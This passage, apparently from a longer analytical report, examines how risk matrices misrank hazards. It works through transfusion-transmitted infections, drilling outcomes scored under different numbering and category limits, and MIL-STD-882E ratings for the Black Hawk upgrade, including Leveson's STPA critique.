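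Epstein-Barr virus came out as medium and TT virus as low. Vatanpour and colleagues found no inversion between the two classes, meaning that every medium infection had a larger expected loss than every low one. This can be true only if Epstein-Barr virus and cytomegalovirus are the only medium infections and the other ten, including HIV, are low. Expected losses in the low class range from about 0.003 to 3, a factor of 1,000.

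Twelve infections make 66 pairs. The matrix orders 20 of them correctly, ties 46 and gets none wrong. A manager who tossed a coin to break the ties would be right in 65 percent of pairs, which is well above chance. In the scattered version of Cox's example, the same method would be right only 49 percent of the time, although the negative correlation there (−0.82) is only slightly stronger. Vatanpour and colleagues quote Levine's view that matrices are "often uninformative and occasionally misleading" when the correlation is negative. The matrix is often uninformative for these infections, since it ties 70 percent of the pairs.

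The correlation is similar to Cox's, but the losses follow a different pattern. On Cox's line, the hazards in the middle have the largest expected losses. Among the infections, expected loss is smallest in the middle (bacterial contamination and hepatitis B and C) and larger at both ends (HIV at one and Epstein-Barr virus at the other).

### Four generated hazards

Because so few infections were above the low class, Vatanpour and colleagues generated four more hazards. The real data had no infections with frequencies between 0.000026 and 0.01. The researchers fitted a curve to the 12 infections and chose two points in this gap. At each point they calculated a 95 percent prediction interval, the range in which a new hazard is expected to fall 95 percent of the time. They created one hazard from each end of each interval, rounding the severities to the values in use.

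The two hazards from the upper ends came out as medium:

- First hazard: 0.00021 × 1,000 = 0.21.
- Second hazard: 0.005 × 100 = 0.50.

TT virus is rated low, but its expected loss is 3, or 10 if read from the fitted curve, as Vatanpour and colleagues do for this comparison. Even the lower figure is 6 times the expected loss from one generated hazard and 14 times that from the other. The matrix ranks two rarer, more severe hazards above a common, mild one with a greater expected loss. It made the same kind of error at the depot, where it ranked the building collapse above the tool breakages.

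These hazards are unusual because each has nearly 30 times the expected loss that the curve predicts at its point in the gap. Only about one new hazard in 40 would be expected to lie even higher. They also have little effect on how well the matrix ranks the hazards overall. The 16 hazards make 120 pairs. If the other two generated hazards, which are mild and rare, count as low, the matrix orders 46 pairs correctly, ties 72 and gets 2 wrong. The manager who breaks ties by tossing a coin would now be right 68 percent of the time, slightly more often than before. Vatanpour and colleagues have shown that this matrix can produce an inversion, but not that it ranks these hazards worse than chance.

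### The colour of one cell

The same inversion follows from the category limits alone, without any generated hazards. TT virus is in the cell for very high frequency and very low severity. With a severity of 10 and a frequency between 0.1 and 1, any hazard in that cell has an expected loss between 1 and 10. In the cells of the two generated hazards, the expected loss is between 0.1 and 1. Yet the matrix rates these two cells medium and the TT virus cell low, so it would rank any hazard in them above TT virus, despite their lower expected loss.

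Changing the TT virus cell from low to medium would remove both inversions and create no new ones among the 16 hazards. The fault therefore lies in how Vatanpour and colleagues coloured this matrix, and someone else using the same categories could have avoided it. (If severity could vary within each category, the ranges would overlap and the order would be wrong often, but not always.)

One could defend the original colouring by arguing that managers should never spend time on an infection that needs almost no treatment, however common it is. That policy is reasonable, but it is not based on expected loss, the standard that Vatanpour and colleagues set for their matrix.

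### How solid the numbers are

The frequency column mixes different quantities. Vatanpour and colleagues describe the figures as prevalence among blood donors, except for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. For that disease they had to use prevalence in the whole population, which they acknowledge probably overstates the risk. But the figures for HIV and hepatitis C match Canadian estimates of the risk that a donation would transmit the infection, which were 1 in 752,000 and 1 in 225,000. The figures for Epstein-Barr virus and cytomegalovirus match the share of donors with antibodies, a sign of past infection. Many recipients have already had these viruses, and a donation from someone with antibodies will often do them no harm.

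This matters because these two viruses are the only infections in the medium class. If only one in 100 of the donations counted for cytomegalovirus caused an illness, its frequency would fall to 0.004 and its expected loss to 0.4. It would then be in the same cell as the second generated hazard. It would still be rated medium, but its expected loss would now be lower than that of TT virus, so the study would contain an inversion between two real infections.

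The figure for TT virus is also doubtful. Researchers have not linked the virus to any disease, but the lowest severity category has a value of 10, so its prevalence of 0.3 becomes an expected loss of 3. If its severity were below 0.7, its expected loss would be lower than that of either generated hazard, and the published inversions would disappear.

Severity is also partly a matter of judgement. Vatanpour and colleagues rated hepatitis C medium, a category meant for moderate injuries and 4 to 15 extra days in hospital. Yet about 80 percent of hepatitis C infections become chronic, and almost half of those patients eventually develop cirrhosis or liver cancer. They rated HTLV one category higher, although only about 5 percent of infected people become seriously ill.

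The calculation also assumes that each severity category is ten times as bad as the one below it. This makes an HIV infection 1,000 times as bad as an Epstein-Barr infection, which often causes no symptoms. If an HIV infection were more than 900,000 times as bad, HIV would have the larger expected loss and still be rated low. This would be an inversion in the opposite direction, with a rare, severe hazard ranked too low. That ratio is extreme, but the absence of inversions among the real infections still depends on the chosen values as well as on the matrix.

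### The authors' advice

Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that Cox's concern is valid but that the problem had limited practical scope in these data. They do not want organisations to abandon risk matrices, because building one can start a useful discussion about what could go wrong and how well prepared people are. They advise using the results to inform decisions, not to determine them.

They also advise analysts to consider how frequency and severity are likely to be correlated before relying on a matrix. This alone would not have helped much here, since the correlation was strongly negative and the matrix still did better than chance. They suggest fitting a risk function where data exist and looking for disagreements with the matrix. That is a stronger check, but they accept that such data are generally lacking.

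They point to a practical approach in Alberta's drinking water safety plans, which give frequency and consequence numerical scores and multiply them to place each risk in the matrix. They think this probably avoids rankings that are worse than chance, provided the scores are valid. The choice of scores is critical. If the categories in the transfusion study were numbered from the lowest up, TT virus would score 1 × 6 = 6 and the two generated hazards would score 3 × 3 = 9 and 2 × 4 = 8, so both inversions would remain. Adding these numbers instead of multiplying them would give 7 for TT virus and 6 for each of the others, which is the correct order.

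### Later studies

Later studies have examined matrices and ratings from several fields, but most had no measured losses to compare them with. *A critical review of risk matrices used in water safety planning* (2023) covered a subject that Vatanpour and colleagues had passed over. It checked the matrices in 12 planning templates from around the world against design criteria from earlier mathematical work, and 11 failed at least one criterion. Definitions of likelihood and impact also varied widely. These results suggest that faults like the one in the TT virus cell may be common, but the review tested no hazards, so it does not show how often such faults cause inversions.

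A comparison on a real construction project found errors in the other direction. *Risk assessment of construction projects using Monte Carlo simulation* (2021) used repeated random sampling to represent uncertainty about the probability and impact of each risk. Its ranking identified rare, high-impact risks that the conventional matrix had missed. However, it ranked risks by expected utility, which depends on the decision maker's attitude to risk. Someone who particularly fears large losses would rank such risks higher even if the matrix had ordered them perfectly by expected loss.

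*Do experts agree when assessing risks?* tested the kind of ratings that go into a matrix. Ten accident investigators assessed 12 real events at a large European airline, and showed only low to moderate agreement on the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk. If trained investigators differ this much about events that have already happened, another team could easily have given the 12 infections different severities.

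Records of actual incidents would provide a more direct test. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, studied lung radiotherapy at a British hospital, using risk priority numbers instead of a matrix. A team of seven identified 36 ways treatment could go wrong. Gilmore and Rowbottom ranked these failures twice, by the usual product and by a three-digit code that puts severity first. Only four failures appeared in both top tens. Treating the wrong patient ranked fourth by the code but outside the top ten by the product. The top failure by the product was giving a breathing instruction when it wasn't needed.

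They then compared the list with two years of incident reports covering 750 patients. Of the 38 incidents, 13 matched none of the failures the team had identified. Most of these were delays or scheduling problems, but they show that a ranking leaves out any hazard the team didn't identify.

The reports could not show which of the two rankings was better, because 34 of the incidents were near misses or departures from procedure and the other four were minor radiation incidents. A hospital would need far more patients, or many more years, to learn how often the severe failures happen. Most organisations that use a matrix have the same difficulty, because they have the fewest records for the rare hazards whose rank is most in doubt.

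## Drilling risks in oil and gas: how category limits and scoring change the order

An analyst without accident records can still test a risk matrix by keeping the hazards the same and changing the numbering or the category limits. If their order changes, the ranking depends partly on choices unrelated to the hazards. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel ran this test on a drilling example in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, presented to the Society of Petroleum Engineers in 2013 and published in 2014.

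Thomas and colleagues also reviewed how their industry used matrices. They searched OnePetro, a database of petroleum engineering papers, and got 527 results. Excluding those from before 2000 left 407, of which 68 promoted the matrix as best practice and demonstrated one. After removing papers that repeated an example, they examined 30, on subjects such as health and safety, hazard analysis and equipment inspection. These papers show what advocates of matrices recommended, which may differ from what most companies did.

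### Three outcomes of one drilling problem

The example comes from a 2010 *World Oil* article by Pritchard and colleagues, who called its matrix typical of the industry. In the example, a well is losing drilling fluid in one section of the hole, which could lead to severe fluid losses, trouble controlling the well, or a blowout (an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas). Thomas and colleagues removed some overlaps between the categories and numbered both scales upwards, so that 6 is the worst.

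| Rank | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 1% | Up to $100,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | $100,000 to $250,000 |
| 3 | 5% to 10% | $250,000 to $1 million |
| 4 | 10% to 20% | $1 million to $5 million |
| 5 | 20% to 40% | $5 million to $20 million |
| 6 | Over 40% | Over $20 million |

A value exactly on a limit belongs to the lower category. The next table compares scores, calculated by multiplying the ranks as in other drilling papers, with expected losses based on the midpoint of each loss range.

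| Outcome | Probability | Midpoint loss | Expected loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe losses | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Well control | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 |

The scores rank the three outcomes in the reverse of their order by expected loss. The two with the highest scores differ by only 4 percent in expected loss, so their order hardly matters. But a blowout ranks last, although its expected loss is twice that of severe fluid losses. The colours agree with the scores. Severe fluid losses are red, which means that the company must act, and the other two outcomes are yellow.

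The $50 million is an assumption, because the top loss category has no upper limit. Thomas and colleagues gave it a range of $20 million to $80 million, with the same ratio of upper to lower limit as the category below. The expected loss from severe losses is at most $2 million (40 percent of $5 million), so a blowout with a 5 percent chance is certainly the greater risk if it would cost more than $40 million. The top category includes even a loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost after the blowout of its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. A 5 percent chance of that loss is an expected loss of $2.5 billion, but it still scores 12.

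### Numbering from the bottom or the top

Some companies give the worst category the lowest number, so a low score means a high priority. Of the 30 papers, five did this and 24 did the opposite (the appendix gives no direction for the remaining one). This choice can change the order of the hazards. Suppose 5 is the worst rank on a five-point scale. Hazard A has a probability rank of 5 and a consequence rank of 1, while hazard B has ranks of 2 and 3.

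| Numbering | Hazard A | Hazard B | First priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| High is worse | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | B |
| Low is worse | 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | A |

The order of the drilling outcomes also changes when lower numbers mean worse. A blowout then scores 5 × 1 = 5, severe losses 2 × 3 = 6 and well control 4 × 2 = 8, so the blowout moves from last to first. An operator and a contractor on the same well who number the categories in opposite directions could therefore agree about every category and still disagree about what to fix first.

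This happens because multiplication gives higher scores to hazards in the middle of both scales, as with the leaking car and aircraft. Those hazards gain priority if a high score means high risk, while hazards at the extremes gain priority if a low score does.

Numbering from the worst category down ranks the blowout correctly but misranks other risks. A catastrophe that would cost $25 million and has a 0.01 percent chance of happening has an expected loss of $2,500 and scores 6 × 1 = 6. It therefore ranks above well control, which has 500 times the expected loss.

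Thomas and colleagues say that the flaws they found are inherent in risk matrices, but this reversal comes from multiplying the ranks and disappears if they are added. Hazard A then scores 6 and B scores 5. With the numbering reversed, lower sums mean higher risk, and A still leads, with 6 to B's 7. Pritchard and colleagues in effect added the ranks, because they treated all cells on the same diagonal as equally risky. Their rule still puts severe losses first, with well control and blowout tied behind them, so the blowout is ranked too low even without multiplication.

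### Moving the category limits

Thomas and colleagues found no established rules for choosing category limits, so they tested how much the choice matters:

1. They kept the lowest category on each scale, up to 1 percent for probability and up to $100,000 for loss.
2. They set each further limit at *n* times the one before. When *n* is 2, the probability limits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 percent. When *n* is 3, they are 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 percent.
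3. They varied *n* on one scale, left the other scale unchanged, and ranked the three outcomes again.

The table shows the scores for three values of *n* on the probability scale, with high as worse.

| *n* | Severe losses | Well control | Blowout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 2.20 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 2.25 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 3 × 6 = 18 |

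Well control ranks first at 2.15, last at 2.20 and second at 2.25, although nothing about the well has changed. It drops to last because one category limit rises from 9.9 to 10.6 percent, passing the 10 percent chance of well-control trouble. It rises to second because another limit rises from 4.8 to 5.1 percent, passing the 5 percent chance of a blowout.

When Thomas and colleagues varied the loss limits using scores where lower meant worse, each of the three outcomes came last at some value of *n*. When higher scores meant worse, the ranking stayed the same but was wrong. It put severe losses first, well control second and blowout third, the reverse of their order by expected loss.

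The example makes the instability look somewhat worse than it is, because all three expected losses are within about a factor of two of each other, too close for categories this wide to separate reliably. Adding the ranks makes the changes smaller but does not eliminate them. All three outcomes have a sum of 10 when *n* is 2.15, well control falls behind at 2.20, and the blowout does too at 2.25.

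### The lie factor

The third flaw concerns what the scores suggest about the size of a risk. Edward Tufte, a writer on the display of data, used the term "lie factor" for graphics whose proportions misrepresent the numbers behind them. Thomas and colleagues adapted it to compare two categories on the same scale:

lie factor = (|V₂ − V₁| / V₁) ÷ (|S₂ − S₁| / S₁)

V is the midpoint of each category's range and S is its rank. A factor of 1 means that the rank rises in proportion to the real value. For loss categories 3 and 4 in the drilling matrix, the calculation is:

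- Change in loss: ($3,000,000 − $625,000) / $625,000 = 3.8.
- Change in rank: (4 − 3) / 3 = 0.333.
- Lie factor: 3.8 / 0.333 = 11.4.

Range compression usually means that different values fall into one category. The lie factor measures a loss of information between categories, where the matrix distinguishes two hazards but understates the gap between them. This distortion varies along the scale. In the drilling matrix, the factor is 2.5 between the first two loss categories, 5.1 between the next two, then 11.4 and 12.7, so a reader cannot correct for it with a single adjustment.

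Thomas and colleagues write that none of the 30 papers gave enough data to calculate the factor, but one of their tables lists average factors for nine of them. All nine papers have an average factor above 1 on at least one scale. The highest is 5,935, for a probability scale on which one category covers 99 percent of the range and another covers 0.001 percent. The top categories of the loss scales were all open-ended, which would have made the factors infinite, so Thomas and colleagues left those categories out.

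The order can be right even when the lie factor is high. If every category is ten times the one below, the factor between ranks 3 and 4 is 27, yet adding the ranks gives the correct order apart from rounding. The factor also depends on how the ranks are numbered. The 11.4 becomes 15.2 if 1 is the worst rank. The factor is best read as a warning against treating scores as quantities, for example by concluding that a 20 is less than twice as bad as a 12.

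Experimental evidence suggests that readers need this warning. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) asked 1,273 people in the UK to compare flood risks on scales where each level was five times the one before. People who saw the levels labelled 1 to 5 answered an average of 7.61 out of 18 questions correctly, compared with 10.39 for those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625.

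Such labels bring the lie factor close to 1. They also make multiplication valid, so reversing the numbering no longer changes the order. Even so, the people who saw them got about four in ten questions wrong.

### Colours and words in the published matrices

All 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's rules for colouring a matrix (explained in the case of redesigned matrices). In eight of them, a risk in a yellow cell could have a greater expected loss than one in a red cell. The drilling matrix has the same fault. A 5 percent chance of losing $250 million is yellow, with an expected loss of $12.5 million, while a 45 percent chance of losing $25 million is red, with an expected loss of $11.25 million.

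A top loss category with no upper limit makes this fault hard to avoid. Any yellow cell in that column can hold a loss of unlimited size, so the only safe choice is to colour the whole column red. But the red cells would then include catastrophes so improbable that their expected loss is trivial.

The papers also used the same words for different frequencies. In one, "frequent" meant more than 0.1 occurrences a year, and in two others it meant more than one. An event that happens once in five years would be "frequent" in the first paper and only "probable" in the other two.

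### Decision analysis and the replies

Thomas and colleagues would replace the matrix with decision analysis, which compares possible actions by the probabilities and values of their outcomes. They give few details, and argue that critics of a method do not have to offer a replacement, just as critics of bloodletting did not have to offer another treatment. To illustrate decision analysis, suppose that one safeguard halves the chance of a blowout, another halves the chance of severe fluid losses, and each costs $700,000. At the midpoint figures, the first saves $1.25 million on average and the second saves $600,000, so only the first is worth buying, even though the matrix ranks severe fluid losses as the higher priority.

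When Bratvold presented the paper, some practitioners replied that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws, according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. Bratvold answered that risk management did not need elaborate simulations, but that using matrices meant "having the wrong conversation". Two later studies by Sutherland and colleagues give the practitioners only limited support. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix compared risks no better than people who read a short paragraph. In the second, the matrix did better on a combined measure of understanding. Participants in both studies saw only one or two risks at a time, whereas a company may want to display dozens.

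In an editorial, Oil IT Journal's editor sympathised with the critique but doubted the numerical alternative. At the same conference, a speaker from the oil company Eni had estimated the cost of major accidents at about one eurocent per barrel. The editor compared this with the $18 billion (€14 billion) that BP might owe in damages for Macondo. At one cent a barrel, covering that sum would take 1.4 trillion barrels, more than the world had ever produced. The comparison suggests that the estimate was too low, although one extreme accident cannot disprove an average. But the comparison is weak evidence against decision analysis, because Eni's method itself used risk matrices.

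Talbot, the practitioner who replied to Cox, objects in *Yet another article about risk matrices* (2023) that severe losses, well-control issues and blowouts "are events, not risks". Each has many possible causes, and Talbot says no tool could assess anything so vague. (The article also promotes software for building matrices.) The definitions are indeed loose. Thomas and colleagues assume the outcomes are independent but admit that a blowout implies a loss of well control.

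Tighter definitions would not correct the order, though. If the analyst splits each outcome by cause into five equally likely types, each type of blowout has a 1 percent chance and scores 1 × 6 = 6, while each type of severe loss has an 8 percent chance and scores 3 × 4 = 12. Merging the outcomes doesn't help either. If half of all well-control problems become blowouts, the combined hazard has a 10 percent chance and an average loss of $31.25 million. It scores 18, still below the 20 for severe losses, although its expected loss is more than twice as large.

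Talbot is more convincing when he says that companies can easily stop multiplying ranks. He also disputes a finding about "centering bias", the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. In six of the papers, 83 percent of probability ranks and 52 percent of consequence ranks were not at either end. Talbot answers that most hazards belong in the middle, because companies deal with the worst ones and don't record the trivial ones. The figures aren't enough to tell whether he is right. If hazards were spread evenly over a five-point scale, 60 percent would have one of the three middle ranks, so the consequence figure may not show any clustering at all.

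### What a fixed numerical standard would change

The standards that oil companies follow recommend matrices but leave much of the design open. The Norwegian NORSOK standards let users adapt the matrix to the problem, and the international ISO standards do not fix the category ranges or colours. The consultancy Primatech says that in process safety, companies build matrices "intuitively but arbitrarily" because no industry or government standard exists.

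A standard that fixed the numbering would end disagreements over scoring direction. If it also fixed the category limits, companies could not move them to get a convenient order, and "frequent" would mean the same thing everywhere. The standard would have to cover colours too. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) describes a survey in which 99 English hospitals all used a five-by-five matrix and multiplied the ranks, but coloured the results in 28 different ways.

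People might not apply the limits as written. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment by Budescu and colleagues in which guidelines defined "very likely" as a probability above 0.9. Participants' interpretations of the phrase still ranged from 0.43 to 0.99.

Hazards close to a category limit would also remain a problem. In the drilling matrix, increasing the chance of a blowout from 5 to 5.1 percent raises its score from 12 to 18 and moves it above well control, but few engineers could defend an estimate that precise.

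A standard would also leave range compression and the lie factor in place, although to the same degree at every company. It could put an upper limit on the top loss category and add others above it, but a scale long enough for Macondo would be little use to a small operator that could not survive a $20 million loss. Every company that followed the standard would also adopt any badly chosen limits, such as those of the wide "remote" band in MIL-STD-882D.

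## The Black Hawk upgrade: when the probability rating is wrong

Most of the earlier examples treated the probability of each hazard as known. On a new aircraft, someone has to estimate it before any accident record exists. A bad estimate can reverse the order of two hazards that the matrix would otherwise rank correctly.

The official safety assessment for an upgrade of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of flight information on the pilots' displays as catastrophic but improbable. A later analysis found realistic ways it could happen.

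### The matrix of MIL-STD-882E

The current military matrix has four risk classes. The table below combines this matrix with the monetary limits for severity and the example probability limits that the Department of Defense printed in the 2012 edition.

| | Catastrophic: $10 million or more | Critical: $1 million to $10 million | Marginal: $100,000 to $1 million | Negligible: under $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
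| Frequent: 0.1 or more | HIGH | HIGH | SERIOUS | MEDIUM |
| Probable: 0.01 to 0.1 | HIGH | HIGH | SERIOUS | MEDIUM |
| Occasional: 0.001 to 0.01 | HIGH | SERIOUS | MEDIUM | LOW |
| Remote: 0.000001 to 0.001 | SERIOUS | MEDIUM | MEDIUM | LOW |
| Improbable: below 0.000001 | MEDIUM | MEDIUM | MEDIUM | LOW |

A hazard that could kill someone is rated catastrophic whatever it would cost. A sixth probability level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist, and no amount of training or warning qualifies a hazard for it. The money limits are mandatory unless a programme gets approval for its own. Most of the probability limits come from an optional appendix, although the limit for "improbable", generally less than one in a million, is also in the main text.

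Unlike the authority matrix of 1993, this one passes Cox's test of weak consistency. Every HIGH hazard has an expected loss of at least $10,000, and every LOW hazard has an expected loss below $1,000. But MEDIUM covers eight of the 20 cells, including improbable catastrophic, improbable marginal and frequent negligible hazards. It includes both a $500,000 loss with a probability below one in a million, where the expected loss is less than 50 cents, and a $90,000 loss with a probability of 0.5, where it is $45,000. Rating a hazard improbable also keeps it out of the top two classes, however large the loss.

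This edition is still in force in 2026, with Change 1, which the U.S. Air Force published on 27 September 2023. The change was meant to reduce harm to civilians in war. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists a new definition of civilian harm, a reference to requirements for limiting it, and minor edits such as contractually binding wording, but no change to the matrix.

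A larger revision may follow. A Defense Department working group looked for an industry standard to replace MIL-STD-882E and rejected the only viable candidate, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix. Two department officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), reported in a briefing that the group had identified 62 gaps in the military standard by October 2024. The Air Force was to prepare a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, if the department's standardization council approved.

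### What the Black Hawk assessment left out

*Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, compares the official assessment of the UH-60MU Black Hawk with her group's analysis. The group used STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method based on her theory of accidents. An STPA analyst looks for actions by a pilot or a computer that would be unsafe in some situation and then works out what could lead to them, whereas many older methods start from parts that could fail. STPA can therefore uncover accidents in which every part works as designed.

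Sikorsky, the manufacturer, dated its assessment January 2012, four months before MIL-STD-882E appeared. A catastrophic, improbable hazard is MEDIUM under that standard, as it was in the 1993 authority matrix. The assessment relied on redundant hardware and a rigorous software development process as safeguards against losing the displays.

Leveson argues that neither redundant hardware nor rigorous software development justified the rating. Redundant hardware protects against parts that wear out at random, but two computers with the same design error can fail together. Rigorous development helps programmers meet the software's requirements, but by her account almost all accidents involving software come from requirements that were wrong or incomplete.

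Her group's analysis found realistic scenarios for every failure that the assessment had dismissed as improbable. It also found ways an accident could happen without any failure. For example, the instruments might work as intended but give the crew too little information in poor visibility. The pilots might then press the pedals too lightly to counter the torque of the main rotor, and lose control.

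The official assessment had also rated the loss of heading information and the loss of communications, among other things, as relatively unlikely. Leveson points out that some of these losses have contributed to Black Hawk accidents. In the friendly-fire accident of 1994, communication broke down between a Black Hawk crew, the controllers in an AWACS radar aircraft and the pilots of F-15 fighters.

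Whether one accident refutes a low probability rating depends on the rating's unit of exposure. Suppose 2,000 helicopters fly 20 million hours in total. If the rating means one accident per million flying hours, about 20 accidents would be normal. If it means a one-in-a-million chance of an accident over the whole life of one helicopter, the chance of even one accident in the fleet is 0.2 percent, and a single accident would be strong evidence that the rating was wrong.

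Leveson also objects that assessors rate failures one at a time and assume the crew will respond correctly. A pilot can probably cope with losing the altitude reading, the airspeed reading or the view outside, but losing all three at once may well cause a crash. A list of single failures doesn't include that combination.

Psychology adds to the error. Drawing on the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Leveson notes that people judge an event improbable when they can't easily think of a way for it to happen. They also tend to stop looking once they have found one cause. If that cause seems implausible, they may underestimate the risk without considering more plausible ones.

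Some low ratings are made in bad faith. Gregorian and Yoo interviewed 23 people involved in military risk management, including safety engineers, programme managers and contractors. They heard of "pencil-whipping", which means filling in the forms with no intention of reducing the risk, and of people who downgraded a risk because a high rating would anger a senior manager.

### An inversion caused by the estimate alone

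An overlooked cause can reverse the order of two risks, as in this invented pair. An assessor estimates a 0.0005 chance that an aircraft's main display will fail during its life, and a 0.0005 chance that the backup will then fail too. Multiplying the two gives 0.00000025, which is improbable. But the assessor has missed a flaw in the software requirements that has a 0.002 chance of blanking both displays. The true probability is therefore about 0.002, or 8,000 times the estimate.

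The other hazard is a hard landing, whose probability the assessor estimates correctly.

| Hazard | Loss | True probability | True expected loss | Rating given | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display loss | $20 million | 0.002 | $40,000 | MEDIUM | HIGH |
| Hard landing | $150,000 | 0.15 | $22,500 | SERIOUS | SERIOUS |

The hard landing ranks first, although the display loss has almost twice its expected loss. The Department of Defense requires a representative of the system's users to agree formally before anyone accepts a SERIOUS or HIGH risk. Because of the mistake, that rule now covers the hard landing but not the display loss.

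The ranking is wrong because of the assessor's probability estimate, not the matrix. On that estimate, the display loss has an expected loss of $5, so it belongs below the hard landing. With the right probability, the matrix would have put the two in the right order.

Ranking by expected loss would not have prevented the error, and would have been more sensitive to it. If the assessor had estimated the probability at 0.0011, just over half the true value, ranking by expected loss would already have put the display loss second, while the matrix would still have put it first. The matrix ties the two risks at SERIOUS for any estimate between one in a million and 0.001, and inverts them only below one in a million. The wide "remote" band, which caused inversions in the 1993 matrices, protects against one here, because the estimate has to be more than 2,000 times too low to produce it.

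Real probability estimates can be wrong by a factor of hundreds. Gregorian and Yoo cite the Boeing 787, for which Boeing predicted one battery failure in 10 million flight hours. Two battery compartments caught fire within the first 52,000 hours. That is one fire in 26,000 hours, about 385 times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more failures in 52,000 hours would have been about 1 in 74,000, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. Measured per flight hour, the predicted rate falls in the improbable band and the observed rate in the remote band, which raises the rating of a catastrophic hazard from MEDIUM to SERIOUS.

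### The naval vessel and the submarine

Leveson's second case is a new naval vessel whose positioning system depended heavily on software. Her group's STPA analysis found gaps in the official risk assessment like those in the Black Hawk's. The vessel entered operation on the basis of the official assessment, without regard to the STPA results. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine, causing extensive damage.

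Leveson writes only that the scenario behind the accident "sounds like" one her group had identified. Even a close match would leave some doubt, because an STPA analysis can produce a great many scenarios, and a long enough list is likely to include one that resembles any later accident. Her article does not give the official assessment's rating for a collision or the priority her group had assigned to the matching scenario.

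The vessel does illustrate another difficulty with rating probability and severity separately, which is that both can depend on the surroundings. If the positioning system fails in open water, the ship may drift harmlessly for an hour. If it fails a few metres from a submarine, a collision is more likely, and so is an expensive one. An assessor who picks a typical probability and a typical severity could underestimate the expected loss, most of which comes from the few hours spent close to other vessels.

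Leveson calls her evidence anecdotal, and most of it comes from her own group. Nobody independent checked whether the scenarios were as likely as she believes. There is also some tension between her claim that nobody can predict likelihood with any accuracy and her description of the scenarios her group found as "relatively likely". Her cases are good evidence that the official assessments omitted important causes, but weaker evidence of how far those omissions distorted the ranking of the hazards.

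### Rating hazards instead of failures

Leveson's first remedy is to rate hazards, such as flying too close to the ground, instead of component failures. The analyst starts with the losses that matter to the people responsible for the system, lists the hazards that could lead to them, and then considers only what could cause those hazards, whether or not it involves a failure.

If one of the Black Hawk's two main generators fails while the rotor blades need de-icing, the crew uses a small auxiliary engine for power. The official assessment included a failure of this engine. The STPA analysis also covered the case where the engine works but the crew does not switch on its generator, perhaps because no clear warning appears. The blades ice up either way, so an assessor who rates only the engine failure underestimates the hazard.

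Rating the hazard also combines the probabilities of its causes. Suppose five independent faults could each destroy a $20 million aircraft, and each has a probability of 0.0005. If the faults are listed separately, each is rated remote and catastrophic, which makes its risk SERIOUS. Their combined probability is about 0.0025, which makes the hazard occasional and its risk HIGH.

This remedy requires no change to the standard. The Department of Defense already tells programmes to assess the accidents each hazard could cause, and Leveson says her proposal is consistent with every edition of the standard. So here she is criticising how people fill in the matrix.

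The Department of the Air Force (2026), in its supplement for the AEDC test complex, explicitly requires analysts to address "the risk of the hazard not the failure" and advises them to consider STPA for software and control systems. But it also tells them to analyse each cause separately unless the causes share the same safeguards and probability level. A hazard with five different causes could still end up as five entries, each rated lower than the hazard as a whole.

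### Replacing likelihood with the strength of controls

Leveson's second remedy is to stop estimating probability directly and rate how well the design can control each cause. She suggests four levels, from strongest to weakest:

1. The design can eliminate the cause.
2. The design can make the cause less frequent or keep it under control.
3. The system or its operators can detect the cause and limit its effects.
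4. Only training and procedures are available.

This is useful early in a project, when engineers know what kinds of safeguard are possible but have no failure data. Leveson's group had already done something similar for NASA, when engineers were comparing hundreds of possible designs for crewed space missions. Past missions were a poor guide to the new technology, so experts rated how effective, costly and difficult the safeguards would be.

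MIL-STD-882E ranks safeguards similarly, with design changes at the top and training and protective equipment at the bottom. Programmes use this ranking to choose a safeguard, but Leveson would also use it in place of the probability rating.

The trouble is that a control's strength does not show how often anyone will need it. Consider two causes that would lead to equally costly accidents:

- A rare electrical fault has a 0.001 chance of occurring in an aircraft's life. Training is the only safeguard. Even if the training never works, the expected number of accidents is 0.001 per aircraft life.
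- An engine overheats 50 times in an aircraft's life, and an automatic system catches 99 percent of these events. The expected number of accidents is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 per aircraft life.

The electrical fault is at level 4 and the overheating at level 3, so the fault ranks as the greater risk even though the overheating causes 500 times as many accidents. The remedy removes the need for a probability estimate but introduces a new way to rank risks in the wrong order.

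Leveson accepts that the four levels may be too simple and that the method assumes stronger controls make accidents less likely. She thinks relying on this assumption is better than applying old hardware failure rates to a new system and making up probabilities for everything else. That may be true for software flaws, which rarely have a meaningful failure rate. Her argument is less convincing for causes with a long record, such as engine overheating.

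The Department of the Air Force's supplement keeps probability levels but limits how low analysts can set them. It puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at 0.001 to 0.1. If a main safeguard depends on people, the lowest level allowed is therefore C, which is "occasional" in MIL-STD-882E. A catastrophic hazard with the pilots' reactions as a main safeguard would then be HIGH in the standard's matrix, and analysts could not rate it MEDIUM.

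The rule can overstate the risk of rare emergencies. If an emergency has a 0.001 chance of occurring and pilots mishandle 1 percent of such cases, the probability of an accident is 0.00001, which is remote. But when analysts have trouble estimating a hazard, rating it too high may be a less serious mistake than rating it too low.

### The STPA-informed matrix

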